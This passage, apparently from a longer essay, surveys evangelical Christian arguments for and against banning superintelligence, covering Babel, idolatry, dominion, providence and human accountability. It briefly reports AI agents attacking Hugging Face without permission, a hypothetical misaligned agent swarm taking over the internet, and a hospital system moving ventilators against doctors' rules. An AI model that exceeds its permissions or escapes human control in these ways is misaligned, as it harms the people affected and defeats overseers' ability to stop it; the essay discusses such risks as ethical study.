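2. God opposed the project itself and stopped it.
3. The people building superintelligence have the same aims.
4. Nobody should take part in a kind of project that God opposes.

Ng supports the comparison with Babel by describing superintelligence as a "singleton", a single decision-maker so powerful that nothing could threaten it. She says that its builders, like Babel's, seek supremacy and glory for humanity and would rather trust what they have made than their Creator. If she is right about their aims, better engineering would not solve the problem, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers perfectly would give them more to be proud of.

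But the argument depends on the builders' motives. A charity that built a superintelligence only to cure childhood cancer would not share Babel's aims. Daniel Cochrane, who works on technology policy in Washington, answers this objection in *The Tower of Babel and the Ideology of AI*, published by Christ Over All. He treats language as a kind of technology and argues that the single language at Babel extended human power beyond its proper limits, whatever people meant to do with it. He thinks AI, which is built from language, is now reuniting the nations that God divided.

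This would place the fault in the technology itself, as a case for never building it must. But it also condemns too much, because any good translation program helps to reunite the nations, and Jambrek lists Bible translation among the tasks Christians already use AI for.

Cochrane does not conclude that people should stop, and he says he is not calling on Christians to become Luddites. In his reading, God did not destroy technology at Babel but scattered the builders, so that competition between peoples would hold them back. In AI, however, competition between companies and countries speeds up development, as Goswami complains. A reader who applied Cochrane's lesson directly might want many rival laboratories, which is close to what the world already has.

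The best evangelical objection to never building superintelligence rests on the purpose of what is built. In *The AI Doc* (2026), a review of a documentary, Jay Watts borrows Pope Leo XIV's comparison of the tower of Babel, built for human glory, with the wall of Jerusalem, which Nehemiah rebuilt to restore a community. By this test, nobody can condemn a superintelligence without knowing what its builders want it for. The Southern Baptist theologian Albert Mohler makes a similar distinction in Decision magazine's *Q & A*. He takes Babel as a warning that people will use any technology to escape humility, but gives thanks for CAT scans and modern anaesthesia. The objection succeeds against a permanent refusal, but it does not answer Ng's criticism of particular companies.

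### Idolatry

The argument from idolatry is about the people who would use a superintelligence as well as those who build it:

1. Ultimate trust and devotion belong to God alone.
2. A superintelligence would seem to know everything and would answer anyone who asked.
3. Many people would therefore trust and serve it as a god.
4. Nobody should make something that they expect people to worship.

Some evidence supports the prediction about worship. Goswami describes a young Christian who explained asking AI for advice every day by saying, "God doesn't answer – but AI does." *Image and Artifact*, an anonymous and undated Christian statement on AI, contrasts today's machines with the idols that the prophets mocked for having mouths but being unable to speak. It says that machines that do speak are a greater temptation. It adds that no machine can become a god, but that people may treat one as a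 god.

Goswami's example also shows a weakness in the argument. The young woman was using an ordinary chatbot, which is narrow AI by his definition, and he accepts narrow AI. If foreseeable idolatry were reason enough not to build a machine, then the chatbot shouldn't have been built either.

Some writers accuse the builders themselves of idolatry. The computer scientist Mark Sears told The Gospel Coalition that superintelligence is "an attempt to create our own God", one that knows everything and is present everywhere. Yet Sears has worked in AI for a decade, plans to start 15 AI companies in five years, and calls AI a tool and a potential gift from God. These views are consistent if the sin lies in some builders' intentions. But then a company that wanted only to sell a better product would not be committing idolatry, even if it built the same machine.

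*Artificial intelligence, Creation, and the Tower Of Babel*, a column in Historic Union County, makes the plainest objection, that a statue has no sin in it until somebody worships it. On this view, the remedy is to stop worshipping. A.G. Elrod, a Christian AI researcher, suggests much the same in remarks quoted by Christianity Today, where he criticises the "open idolatry of some AGI boosters" and urges Christians to answer it by honouring God.

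The bronze serpent is a harder case than the statue. In Numbers 21, Moses makes it at God's command, and Israelites with snakebites look at it and live. Centuries later, in 2 Kings 18, King Hezekiah smashes it because people are burning incense to it. His example shows that worship can justify destroying an object that was innocent at first. But Christians believe that God knew what would become of the serpent when he ordered Moses to make it, so foreseeable idolatry cannot always make it wrong to create something. A defender of the argument could reply that God may command what people should not risk on their own authority. That would justify great caution, but it is a weak basis for a rule without exceptions.

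### Dominion

The argument from dominion has three premises:

1. God gave humans the rule of the earth, including whatever they make from it.
2. This rule is a duty, so humans may not hand it to something else.
3. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything would end up ruling, even if it obeyed orders.

Ng says that the command to subdue the earth covers AI, so she objects to any plan for AI to supersede humanity. Others have voiced the same fear more recently. The Oxford mathematician John Lennox warned in 2026 that technology meant to serve people can come to master them, according to Klett's *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox*. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel told an online meeting of Indian evangelicals in October 2026 that technology was in danger of ruling the people it was meant to serve, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot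 become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. Samuel also said that making tools had been part of God's design for humanity since creation.

The third premise matters most, because the case for permanent refusal has to cover machines that obey people as well as machines that don't. Suppose a health minister asks a superintelligence for advice on every decision. The advice is always better than her own judgment, and patients die when she ignores it. After a year she approves whatever the machine recommends. She can still overrule it or switch it off, so she has control in the strict sense, but she has stopped governing. No safety test would have prevented this, because the machine worked as it should.

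*Image and Artifact*, by contrast, describes the invention and use of tools, "computational ones not excepted", as a lawful exercise of dominion. A minister who used a superintelligence to halve the number of infant deaths would be ruling the earth well. The law could also reserve certain decisions for people, as the 2019 signers wanted. The minister's mistake was to stop thinking, which other ministers might not do.

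The argument therefore shows that people must not let a superintelligence govern. To show that they must never build one, it also needs the premise that they could not resist letting it govern. That premise is a prediction about human weakness, and evangelicals have more reason than most to accept it because they believe that sin affects everything people do. *Image and Artifact* also states that not everything people can make ought to be made. An opponent of building superintelligence could use this principle, but the paper does not apply it to that question.

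### Work as a calling

In Genesis 2, before anyone has sinned, God puts the man in the garden to cultivate and keep it. Evangelicals conclude that work is part of what God made people for, not just a way to earn a living. If a superintelligence did every mental task better and more cheaply than people, employers would have little reason to hire anyone for mental work. An evangelical could argue that nobody should build a machine that would take away a calling God gave to everyone.

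The signers of the 2025 letter to Trump came close to this argument, which applies even to an obedient machine. *Image and Artifact* calls work a divine calling and says it is unjust to discard people because a machine is cheaper. Neither document concludes that superintelligence should never exist.

But a calling is not the same as a paid job. According to Louis Darrouzet's *When AI Promises Salvation, Christians Should Pay Attention* (2026), Elon Musk expects AI to make most jobs optional and provide everyone with a high income. In that world people could still raise children, grow vegetables or visit the sick, even if a machine could give better advice about all three. Genesis 3 also presents painful toil as a consequence of human sin, and *Image and Artifact* counts relief from toil among AI's real benefits.

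A defender could answer that earlier inventions moved people from one kind of work to another, while a superintelligence would leave them no other kind of mental work to move to. This answer is serious if people need others to depend on their work. But it is a better reason to share the income and keep some jobs for humans than to ban superintelligence forever.

### The difficulty with the image of God

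None of these four arguments starts from the image of God, although evangelicals invoke that doctrine more than any other when they discuss AI. This is because most evangelicals now explain the doctrine in a way that makes it hard to use against superintelligence.

*Image and Artifact* says that every human being has the dignity of God's image from conception, "irrespective of capacity, usefulness, or intelligence". It denies that the image consists merely in intelligence or the use of language. In 2023, the Southern Baptist messengers took much the same position. Mitchell Bahnsen, in *Against Luddites and Technocrats*, reaches the same view through the Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck, who defined humans by the unity of body and soul rather than by reason alone.

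Evangelicals have a strong reason to explain the doctrine this way. If dignity depended on intelligence, an unborn child or a woman with advanced dementia would have less of it than a professor. Because dignity is God's gift, all three have it equally.

The same reasoning applies when anyone is compared with a machine. If a professor's dignity does not depend on her performance, a machine that outperforms her does not reduce it. The doctrine therefore provides no direct reason against building a superintelligence, as Watts openly accepts. He writes that God "never promised that man would be the ultimate being within His creation" and reminds readers that Christians already believe in spiritual forces beyond human imagination. If the existence of angels does not diminish human dignity, it is hard to see why a superintelligent machine would.

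The doctrine forbids using such a machine to kill, enslave or degrade people, but an owner who could control the machine could avoid those uses.

One way to resolve this would be to treat intelligence as part of God's image again. In *The Ethics of Superintelligent Design*, Paul Golata (2018), who has taught at Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary according to the engineering website Wevolver, says that Christians explain rationality and intelligence as part of being made in God's image. On his view, a superintelligence might seem to rival something sacred. But the more someone ties God's image to intelligence, the less securely the woman with dementia bears it, and few evangelicals would accept that. Golata himself argues that a superintelligence would fall under the authority of Christ, and he wants Christian ethics built into it. He does not use the link between intelligence and God's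 image to argue against building one.

Jambrek and Ng appeal to wisdom instead. Jambrek says that only God gives wisdom, so people who try to make a wise machine are in conflict with God. *Image and Artifact* replies, in effect, that a machine that does not fear God can't be wise at all. If that is right, no one can build a wise machine, and only the attempt can be forbidden. Attempting to take God's place could still be a sin, but the sin would lie in the builder's intention, as it did with Babel. Likewise, if Samuel is right that no machine can become conscious, Goswami's objection to conscious machines applies only to the attempt to build one. In any case, a superintelligence would not need to be wise or conscious.

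The idea of human dominion supports a partial case against superintelligence. In Genesis 1 God announces that he will make humans in his image and, in the same sentence, that they will rule over the animals. Some Christians understand the image as this role of ruling on God's behalf. On this reading, a machine that took over the role would offend against the image, whatever its intelligence. But the objection would not apply to a superhuman AI that answered questions about proteins and had no other power, because humans would keep their role.

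The idolatry argument gives weaker support for never building superintelligence, because it depends on how people respond to the system. People might not worship a superintelligence that ran a power grid and never spoke to the public.

An evangelical can still argue that superintelligence should never be built by adding to the doctrine of dominion a prediction that people who own a superintelligence will always end up letting it rule. Someone may reasonably believe this, but it is a claim about human behaviour that evidence could count against, and a church could accept every doctrine in this chapter's arguments and still reject the prediction.

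### Preaching on the end times

Many churchgoers are more likely to hear about AI in a sermon on the end of the world than in an argument about dominion. Tim Higgins's Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a God Problem Stretching From the Vatican to the Baptist Pulpit* (2026) describes a sermon on the Book of Revelation at Gospel Light Baptist Church, a congregation of about 150 in Orangeburg, South Carolina. "AI wants to be God," Pastor Joseph Hutchinson told the congregation. He said that members' questions had prompted the sermon and that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had heard no greater anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy. He also said that predictions of doom lead people to decide that the preacher and the Bible must have been right.

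Darrouzet's article for the Dallas Express draws on Revelation 13, in which an image of a beast speaks and nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. He suggests that a superintelligence could give such an image its voice, perform false miracles and track every purchase. He expects the Antichrist, the final enemy of Christ, to be a human who uses the machine as a tool. He believes AI has no soul and cannot truly rebel against God, so he could not take Hutchinson's phrase "wants to be God" literally.

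Prophesying that something will come is different from saying that nobody should build it. Darrouzet makes the prediction, with some caution, but does not ask anyone to stop building. He says that technology is not inherently evil and tells Christians to love God and their neighbours, use discernment and put their hope in Christ. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), an opinion article on the end times, asks how Christians can capture the technology for God's glory and the spread of the Gospel.

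Prophecy does not excuse the builders either. In Matthew 26, Jesus says that his betrayal will happen as scripture foretold, and then pronounces woe on the man who betrays him. A Christian who believed that Revelation foretold superintelligence could therefore still think it wicked to build it. But they would need a separate argument that it is wicked, because the Bible also foretells things that Christians welcome, such as the preaching of the Gospel to all nations.

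Belief in a prophecy can weaken the will to campaign for a ban, because believers may think no treaty could prevent what God has ordained. Jambrek writes that AI's rebellion against God will go so far that only God can solve it, and that a superintelligence which destroyed humanity might serve God's purpose by preparing for the second coming of Christ. Goswami, by contrast, says that disaster is not inevitable and cites the treaties on nuclear weapons and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as proof that governments can pull back. He too asks Christians to pray, but for restraint among the people building the machines.

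## Evangelicals who see no need for a ban

Goswami thinks governments can still pull back from superintelligence. Other Christians doubt that anyone will build it soon, trust God with the outcome, or would rather help build AI than stop it. Few evangelicals are known to have argued in print against a ban. More often, they give reasons not to worry that would make a ban seem unnecessary.

### Doubts about whether anyone can build it

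James Spencer is president of the D. L. Moody Center, has a doctorate from Trinity Evangelical Divinity School and teaches at Wheaton College's graduate school. In *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine*, Spencer (2025) calls the path to superintelligence more like science fiction than science. He takes his technical case from two critics of the industry's methods. The writer Cal Newport argued that AI companies had gained less and less from training language models (the systems behind chatbots) on more text, and had turned to refining the models after training, which was likely to bring only gradual improvement. The AI scientist Yann LeCun called language models a "dead end" and was starting a company to build AI that understands its surroundings and can reason about cause and effect.

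Even so, Spencer writes, "I don't know if superintelligence is possible," and accepts that somebody may work out how to build it. He doubts the current approach and the industry's timetable, and he does not discuss a ban.

Spencer's evidence is weaker than it looks. LeCun was starting a company because he expected a different method to work, so his opinion is a reason to doubt language models but not superintelligence. A ban would cover either method. Gradual improvements can also add up to a large one. Spencer wrote in November 2025, about eight months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were not superintelligent, but the attack suggests that the technology had not stalled.

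Evangelicals Now also interviewed Christian scientists and thinkers whom it did not label as evangelicals, and they had different doubts. David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist (not the reviewer Jay Watts), said the belief that superintelligence is inevitable is "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". On a materialist view, a human being is only matter that processes information, so engineers should eventually arrange other matter to do it better. Someone who believes people are more than matter has no reason to expect this.

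But Watts's claim that superintelligence is not inevitable fits a ban at least as well as it fits doing nothing. Superintelligence could still be possible. Supporters of a ban also believe it is not inevitable, or they would have no reason to ask for one.

He added that machines could completely replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity, while people lived for millennia without it. This is a fair reason to doubt total extinction, but it is less reassuring about smaller disasters, because hospitals and water systems now depend on electricity. Watts granted that losing it would matter for the way people live today. He also thought that superintelligent robots, if they ever existed, would probably split into factions and destroy one another, but he did not explain how people would avoid being harmed in the conflict.

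John Wyatt doubted that AI would cause human extinction but accepted that it could do catastrophic damage. He worried most about AI agents in the hands of "unscrupulous and evil-intentioned human beings". Someone who shared his view might put laws against misuse ahead of a ban on superintelligence, because criminals can do harm with much weaker systems.

Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about the companies' motives because they had begun to call for caution just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. Yet he said that AI "potentially endangers much" and pointed out that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years. This weakens his first remark, since those people had no share price to protect and must have had another reason for their warnings.

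David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, saw hype on both sides, from companies raising money for a utopia and from politicians and journalists afraid of Armageddon. An essay in Christianity Today (2025) went further, treating both the most hopeful and the most fearful expectations of AGI as forms of faith, each with something like a doctrine of the last days. The comparison may explain the forecasts' appeal, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a person can believe a true forecast for bad reasons. Wilkinson concluded that people "need to tread carefully", which is hardly an argument against restrictions.

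### A machine without a mind

Many Christians have a deeper reason for doubt. They believe a mind is not a mechanism. An article from the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity (CBHD) contrasts two ideas of intelligence. AI developers usually mean the ability to achieve goals, while researchers who study human thought describe something with many layers that depends on having a body and living among other people. If human intelligence is of this second kind, better software will not produce it, regardless of computing power.

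Spencer makes a related argument from Proverbs, which teaches that the fear of the Lord is the beginning of knowledge. A machine that cannot fear God, he argues, will miss the most important pattern in the world and can never be wise. He treats knowledge as content, intelligence as the capacity to use it, and wisdom as how someone uses it. He also objects to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Spencer suspects that the builders' domains of interest leave out responding to God.

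All of this may be true, and it supports the claim that a machine cannot have a mind like a human one. Whether a machine can outperform humans is a separate question. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a series of steps on somebody else's computers without permission, and they did not need a body, a community or a conscience to do it.

A defender of the argument could reply that some mental tasks require a mind. Comforting a widow might be one, if real comfort has to come from someone who can grieve. A machine would then fall short of the stricter definition of superintelligence, "essentially all cognitive tasks". But it could still be better than everyone at designing viruses, breaking into banks or planning a war, and those abilities worry supporters of a ban. *God, Humanity and AI*, an article from the Seventh-day Adventist Church's Trans-European Division, also defines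 the danger by what a system can do. It describes AGI by performance, range and autonomy rather than by any inner life, and says people would gradually give up control to such systems even without a sudden leap in their abilities.

Spencer's point about wisdom may even suggest that the danger is greater. If he is right, a superintelligence would have more capacity than any person but no wisdom, a combination that usually worries Christians in a human ruler.

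In *What must AI do to be saved?*, Russell Moore (2025) recalls an ethics exam he set at Southern Seminary almost 20 years earlier. The exam described a future pastor talking to Aiden, an artificially intelligent cyborg at a church's summer programme who wants to repent of his sins and become a Christian. Before students could ask whether Aiden had a soul, they had to grant that a machine might talk like a boy. Someone who firmly denies that such a machine has a soul has still granted that it might talk like a boy.

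No one can prove from the events of 2026 that a machine will outperform everyone at everything, but a sceptic still has to decide how much doubt is enough to dismiss the risk. Eileen Monte, a columnist for Baptist News Global, raises this question with readers who have learned to distrust prophecies of doom. In *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, Monte (2026) calls their suspicion "a form of stewardship", then asks them to consider a safety researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade is above one in ten. Monte writes that Christians are people who count the cost, and that the shepherd in the parable leaves 99 sheep to look for one because "one is not a rounding error".

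Even if the researcher exaggerates tenfold, the chance is still one in a hundred, and nobody would put a child on an aeroplane with those odds. A sceptic can answer that an aeroplane's odds come from counting flights, while the researcher's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. A ban would also have drawbacks, such as medicines that arrive late or never. These are good reasons to dispute the number but not to treat it as zero, and neither Wyatt nor Merrifield treats the risk of disasters short of extinction as zero.

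### Trust in God's rule

The signers of the 2019 statement do not fear what is to come, and the drafters of the Brentwood Statement trust that nothing people create will surprise God. Neither group used this trust to argue against a ban. Someone who wanted to could reason as follows:

1. God governs history and has promised that Christ will return.
2. According to 1 Thessalonians 4, some believers will still be alive when he does.
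3. No machine can therefore kill everyone first.
4. Nobody needs to ban superintelligence in order to prevent something that God has ruled out.

An evangelical who reads the passage literally has good reason to accept the first three steps. The fourth is harder to accept, because the promise leaves room for almost any disaster short of extinction. A machine could kill half of humanity and still leave billions of people alive to see Christ return. Similarly, God promises in Genesis 9 never again to destroy all life with a flood, but Christians in low-lying countries still build dykes against smaller floods.

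Belief in providence does not change the odds of these smaller disasters either. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an essay on the evangelical website Christ Over All, describes God as the source of innovation, who "providentially oversees its development and use". It cites Isaiah 54:16 in support, where God has created both the smith who forges a weapon and "the ravager to destroy". In the next verse God promises his people that no weapon forged against them will succeed, but this can hardly mean physical safety, since Christians have died by weapons in every century.

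A believer knows that God governs the outcome but doesn't know what it will be. A pastor who insures a church against fire pays the same premium as the shop owner next door, for the same reason. The pastor also has only the same evidence as everyone else for estimating the danger from AI.

The doctrine does forbid despair, and it may also prevent the kind of panic in which people accept any remedy, including a bad law. But the Bible gives examples of people who trusted God's promise and took precautions anyway. In Acts 27, an angel tells Paul during a storm at sea that God will spare everyone aboard his ship. When the sailors try to slip away in the lifeboat, Paul warns the centurion that the others cannot be saved unless the sailors stay, and the soldiers cut the boat loose. Paul evidently believed that God would keep the promise through the sailors' work. In Matthew 4, the devil quotes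 a psalm about protecting angels and invites Jesus to jump from the temple, and Jesus refuses to put God to the test. A Christian could make the same objection to a company that gambled with everyone's lives and trusted God to prevent the worst.

Several writers combine trust with caution. On the day in 2019 that the ERLC released its statement expressing no fear of AI, Moore told the audience that no issues kept him "awake at night like those surrounding technology and artificial intelligence", according to the ERLC's *What just happened?*. In a May 2024 column about chatbots and the church, he wrote that Christians "should fear no evil", since no new technology could overcome a shepherd who leads his flock with his voice. He added that they had to be ready for a very different future, and that he was not sure they were.

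The Christ Over All essay argues from the same beliefs that God gave people the work of leading, mentoring, parenting and shepherding, and that they may not hand it to AI. The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright also urged Christians in December 2026 not to surrender their God-given responsibility, according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026). He rejected end-times speculation about the Antichrist as a "very American" concern, but he did not treat AI as harmless.

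Others appeal to trust in God mainly to counter fear of AI. An article posted on TaxProf Blog quotes Proverbs 3:5, "Trust in the Lord", against American evangelicals who treat AI as the embodiment of all evil and run from it. The article says this reaction lacks prudence and depth, so even here trust is supposed to make people think harder. The criticism does not apply to most supporters of a ban on superintelligence, who welcome other kinds of AI.

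Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian advocacy group, wants churches to respond "not with alarm, but with conviction". He sees truth and faithful discipleship as the answer to AI's pressure on "who we are becoming". This is sensible advice for a teenager who confides in a chatbot, but it has no effect on a laboratory training a dangerous system, because the engineers there may never have attended church.

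### Helping to build it

Christians who want to take part in building AI argue that if they stay away, other people will make all the choices about how it is trained. Older programs followed written rules, while today's systems learn from examples and correction, so whoever chooses the examples and makes the corrections can pass on a worldview. The Christ Over All essay compares such a system to a trainee and says that people now "shepherd" AI more than they control it. It cites Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Black Vikings and a female pope, a result that Google attributed to training.

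The essay also appeals to history, noting that missionaries walked on roads built by Roman engineers and that early Christians soon gave up scrolls for the codex, the ancestor of the modern book. The essay concludes that AI is "here to stay". This is surely right about chatbots and medical software, but it cannot apply to superintelligence, which does not exist yet.

Steele Billings, the president of Gloo AI, said of AI that "we are called to shape it" in an interview for Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* in November 2026. He expects a "tidal wave of change" that most people, including some of his own family, do not see coming. Billings led development of a benchmark that measures how much AI systems contribute to human well-being. In October his company held its fourth annual hackathon in Boulder, Colorado, where teams built AI tools meant to help people flourish.

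Gloo is listed on Nasdaq and sells software and AI tools to churches and large religious charities. It stands to earn more if Christians decide they must engage with AI, so Billings has a commercial interest in the calling he describes. Merrifield's suspicion of companies that urge caution applies equally to a company that urges participation. A commercial motive doesn't show that the speaker is wrong in either case, but it is a reason to look for the same argument from someone with no financial stake in it.

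In a Wall Street Journal article, Walter Kim argued that a pro-human outlook on AI "won't emerge spontaneously" and that "We must shape AI before it shapes us." He also supports the conditional prohibition on superintelligence. His example shows that wanting to shape AI is compatible with supporting that prohibition.

Other efforts at participation are less commercial. Collin Hansen of The Gospel Coalition said that hardly anyone had wanted to talk about AI in 2023 and 2024, and announced a group for technology professionals, led by a fellow of the network's Keller Center. These professionals know far more about AI than most pastors do, but many of them earn their living from the industry, which may make it harder for them to recommend stopping any part of it.

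AI companies have also sought religious advice. Anthropic hosted a meeting with Christian leaders, and its spokesperson said it was important for religious communities and others to help shape AI. The company also had a political reason to listen. Higgins described opposition from the pulpit as a new political risk for Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, at a time when some Americans were already unhappy about AI data centres.

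Front Porch Republic's *Techn-Kings, Micro-Colleges, and Groupthink* (2026) criticized the meeting, arguing that anyone who thinks an algorithm can have a moral character is unlikely to hold a productive conversation about aligning AI with human goods. The 2019 signers would agree that an algorithm cannot have a moral character, since they denied that technology could be a moral agent. But Christians could help a company make its system lie less often without believing that it is honest in the way a person is.

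The greater weakness of participation is that it gives people much less influence over whether a company builds a system than over how the system behaves. A Christian engineer might do real good by persuading her laboratory to make its chatbot more careful with suicidal users. But if she then said that the laboratory should not train its next, far more powerful model, her managers could train it anyway. Gloo's benchmark has a similar limit, because a system could do a great deal for its users' well-being and still be impossible to stop.

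Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 illustrates the problem, although nothing suggests his reasons were religious. Monte reports that he had done research for three years at two leading AI companies. When he left, he wrote that the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and are building it anyway.

A supporter of participation could answer that if careful people leave or a ban drives them out, careless people will finish the work. This is the best argument for continuing to take part. It has force where a ban would bind only some builders, but it is much weaker against a ban that binds all of them.

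### Russell Moore's reply

Russell Moore answers these views as a fellow evangelical in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, a column published in Christianity Today in September 2026 (Moore, 2026). He takes up the warnings that AI executives had begun to give. According to the column's standfirst, the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are "almost beyond human control", and Moore asks why no one cares.

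Moore trusts in providence and was not worried about machine consciousness in 2019, but he still takes the executives seriously. He also expects AI to change ordinary life a great deal. In February, he told readers of *Moore to the Point* that the way they thought about work and calling was about to change dramatically, though God and his will would not change (Moore, 2026).

The title of the September column contains an answer to Merrifield. Awful people can tell the truth, so distrust of the executives is no reason to ignore what they say. A company that calls its product dangerous invites regulators to restrict it, which makes the warning more believable, but it also advertises the product's power. It is better to look for evidence that does not depend on the executives' honesty, such as the attack on Hugging Face and, to a lesser degree, Coxon's decision to quit his job.

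"Almost beyond human control" may overstate what the executives had conceded. According to Evangelicals Now, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned mainly about the near future. He thought that within a year a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could hypothetically take over the whole internet and cause a financial catastrophe. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed his call for a slowdown, which did not require believing that they had already nearly lost control.

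The column is harder for Billings to answer than for Merrifield. The executives have more power to shape AI than any Christian adviser or hackathon team will ever have. If even they fear losing control of it, adding more believers to the process will not be enough, however good their values are.

People who take the warning seriously can still disagree about the remedy. Amodei wanted to slow the race, while 70 British MPs and peers wanted their government to adopt an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. If Moore persuaded an evangelical that the executives might be right, that person could support either approach or decide that strict testing was enough.

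## Whether human accountability forbids machines nobody can control

Evangelicals disagree about whether to ban superintelligence, but nearly all of them agree that people must answer for what machines do. If that principle forbids building a machine nobody can control, most evangelicals are already committed to a prohibition that no known church body has voted for. Whether it does depends on what they mean by responsibility. The principle forbids such a machine if it includes a duty to keep dangerous things under control, as some biblical laws do, but not if it only determines who takes the blame.

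### The argument

The argument from accountability to prohibition runs as follows:

1. Humans may not cede moral responsibility to a machine.
2. To answer for an act, a person must be able to foresee it, direct it or stop it.
3. Nobody could foresee, direct or stop the acts of an uncontrollable superintelligence.
4. Nobody could therefore answer for those acts, so building the machine would cede responsibility for them.
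5. So nobody may build it.

No evangelical church is known to have argued in full that human accountability forbids machines nobody can control, but philosophers have discussed a similar argument for two decades. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises when "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he thought society had to either ban such a machine or accept that no one is responsible for what it does. Evangelicals who say that humans may never cede responsibility cannot accept the second option, so they seem to have to support a ban.

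### What "can or should" means

In Article 3 of the 2019 statement, the signers denied that humans "can or should" cede their responsibility to AI. The word "can" weakens the argument that human accountability forbids machines nobody can control. If people cannot cede responsibility, the makers of such a machine remain responsible for everything it does, so they have not broken a rule against ceding responsibility by building it.

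The signers also wrote that God will judge humanity for its own actions "and that of the tools we create". *Image and Artifact* more bluntly denies that a system's autonomy or opacity relieves its makers of responsibility, and warns that blaming the machine will be no defence before Christ. This view is the best objection to the premise that humans may not cede responsibility, because if makers always remain responsible, the premise forbids something that never happens.

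The argument may still succeed as a claim about what people should do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes blame for past harm from the duty to prevent future harm. A father who leaves a toddler alone beside a swimming pool cannot pass the blame to anyone else if she drowns. But he has already abandoned his duty to watch her, even if she never goes near the water.

On this reading, people cannot pass blame to a machine and should not abandon their duty to prevent harm. Makers who release a machine they can neither direct nor stop have abandoned that duty and are still to blame for what the machine does, so the release is wrong even before the machine hurts anyone.

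The drafters probably did not have this distinction in mind. But they evidently thought blame was not enough in war, since they also required human oversight or review of lethal action.

Someone can also be to blame without anyone being able to tell who. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* says that designers can claim they built only an early framework, testers that the system met every requirement, managers that they relied on experts, and operators that the system acted by itself. Jonathan Bartlett, defending the 2019 statement in Mind Matters, conceded that the chain of responsibility is often ambiguous, especially for consumers, but insisted that at least one human is always at the end of it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an agent may keep running after its owner dies.

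Unlike God, a court cannot judge a dead owner or divide the blame exactly. Evangelicals who want people to answer to one another as well as to God therefore have a reason to oppose building machines whose failures no court could trace to anyone.

### Answering for what nobody controlled

The premise that answering for an act requires foresight or control has some mathematical support. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set four conditions for dividing responsibility among the individual members of a group of people and AI systems:

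- Nobody is responsible for an outcome they did not help to cause.
- Nobody is responsible for more than they could predict.
- For every type of outcome, at least one member bears a substantial share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

They proved that, in their model, no division meets all four conditions once the machines pass a certain level of autonomy and people and machines influence each other in a loop. More auditing or oversight does not help while the machines remain that autonomous.

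In one of their examples, a hospital system moves ventilators between patients against the doctors' rules, and a patient then dies. If the doctor could foresee enough to bear a tenth of the responsibility and the developer enough to bear three tenths, nobody would bear the other six tenths.

Tibebu and Shemtaga do not conclude that society must ban such systems. They suggest holding groups jointly responsible, as courts sometimes do when several defendants cause a single harm. Evangelicals could accept that solution, or they could hold people responsible for more than they foresaw. *Image and Artifact* moves toward the second option by holding makers responsible for consequences they "ought to foresee".

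The best objection to the premise is that people are often held responsible for acts they could not control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink and drive. Ethicists call this link between a harm and an earlier choice "tracing", and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) extends it to someone who encouraged the driver to drink.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports the scholars Fraser and Suzor's stricter view that accountability makes sense only if one party has both knowledge and control at the same time. But it also suggests avoiding this requirement by holding people responsible because they chose AI as their means of doing something. A company that released an uncontrollable machine would then be responsible for whatever followed.

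This objection refutes the premise but supports the conclusion. The drunk driver is guilty because he should not have driven, and the police can arrest him even if he gets home without hitting anyone. Likewise, if a company is guilty of what its machine does because it chose to release a machine it could not control, then its wrongdoing was the release itself.

An evangelical can therefore drop the premise about foresight and control and argue more simply that people must keep the dangerous things they make under control, so they must not build a superintelligence they could not control.

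This version of the argument needs a reason to think that people have a duty to keep machines under control, because being accountable for a choice does not by itself make the choice wrong. A surgeon is accountable for a risky operation even when she was right to attempt it.

### The ox and the parapet

Exodus 21 requires people to stone an ox that kills someone. If the ox has never gored anyone before, its owner is not liable. But if the ox was known to gore and its owner "has been warned but has not kept it in" (Biblia, *Exodus 21:28–36*), he must die too, unless he is allowed to pay a ransom for his life. In a 2022 Christianity Today article, the Old Testament scholar Michael LeFebvre calls this wilful negligence, which the law punishes as though the owner had killed the victim.

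Biblical law does not forbid keeping oxen. LeFebvre points out that Israel could have banned them to prevent goring, and cites Proverbs 14:4, which attributes abundant crops to the ox's strength. An opponent of a ban on superintelligence can therefore argue that the Bible deals with dangerous property by making its owner answer for it. On this reading, the Bible does not forbid building a machine just because its builders would certainly be guilty of any harm it did.

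But the warned owner's offence was failing to confine the ox. He could have obeyed the law by building a stronger fence, but if no fence would hold the animal, he could obey only by getting rid of it. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would be like that ox.

The size of the harm also matters, because no company could pay a ransom for a million lives as an owner might for one. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend negligence law to some harms that AI models cause by behaving much like human wrongdoers. That would help a customer whom a model had cheated, but it would be little use after a disaster that bankrupted the company or destroyed the courts.

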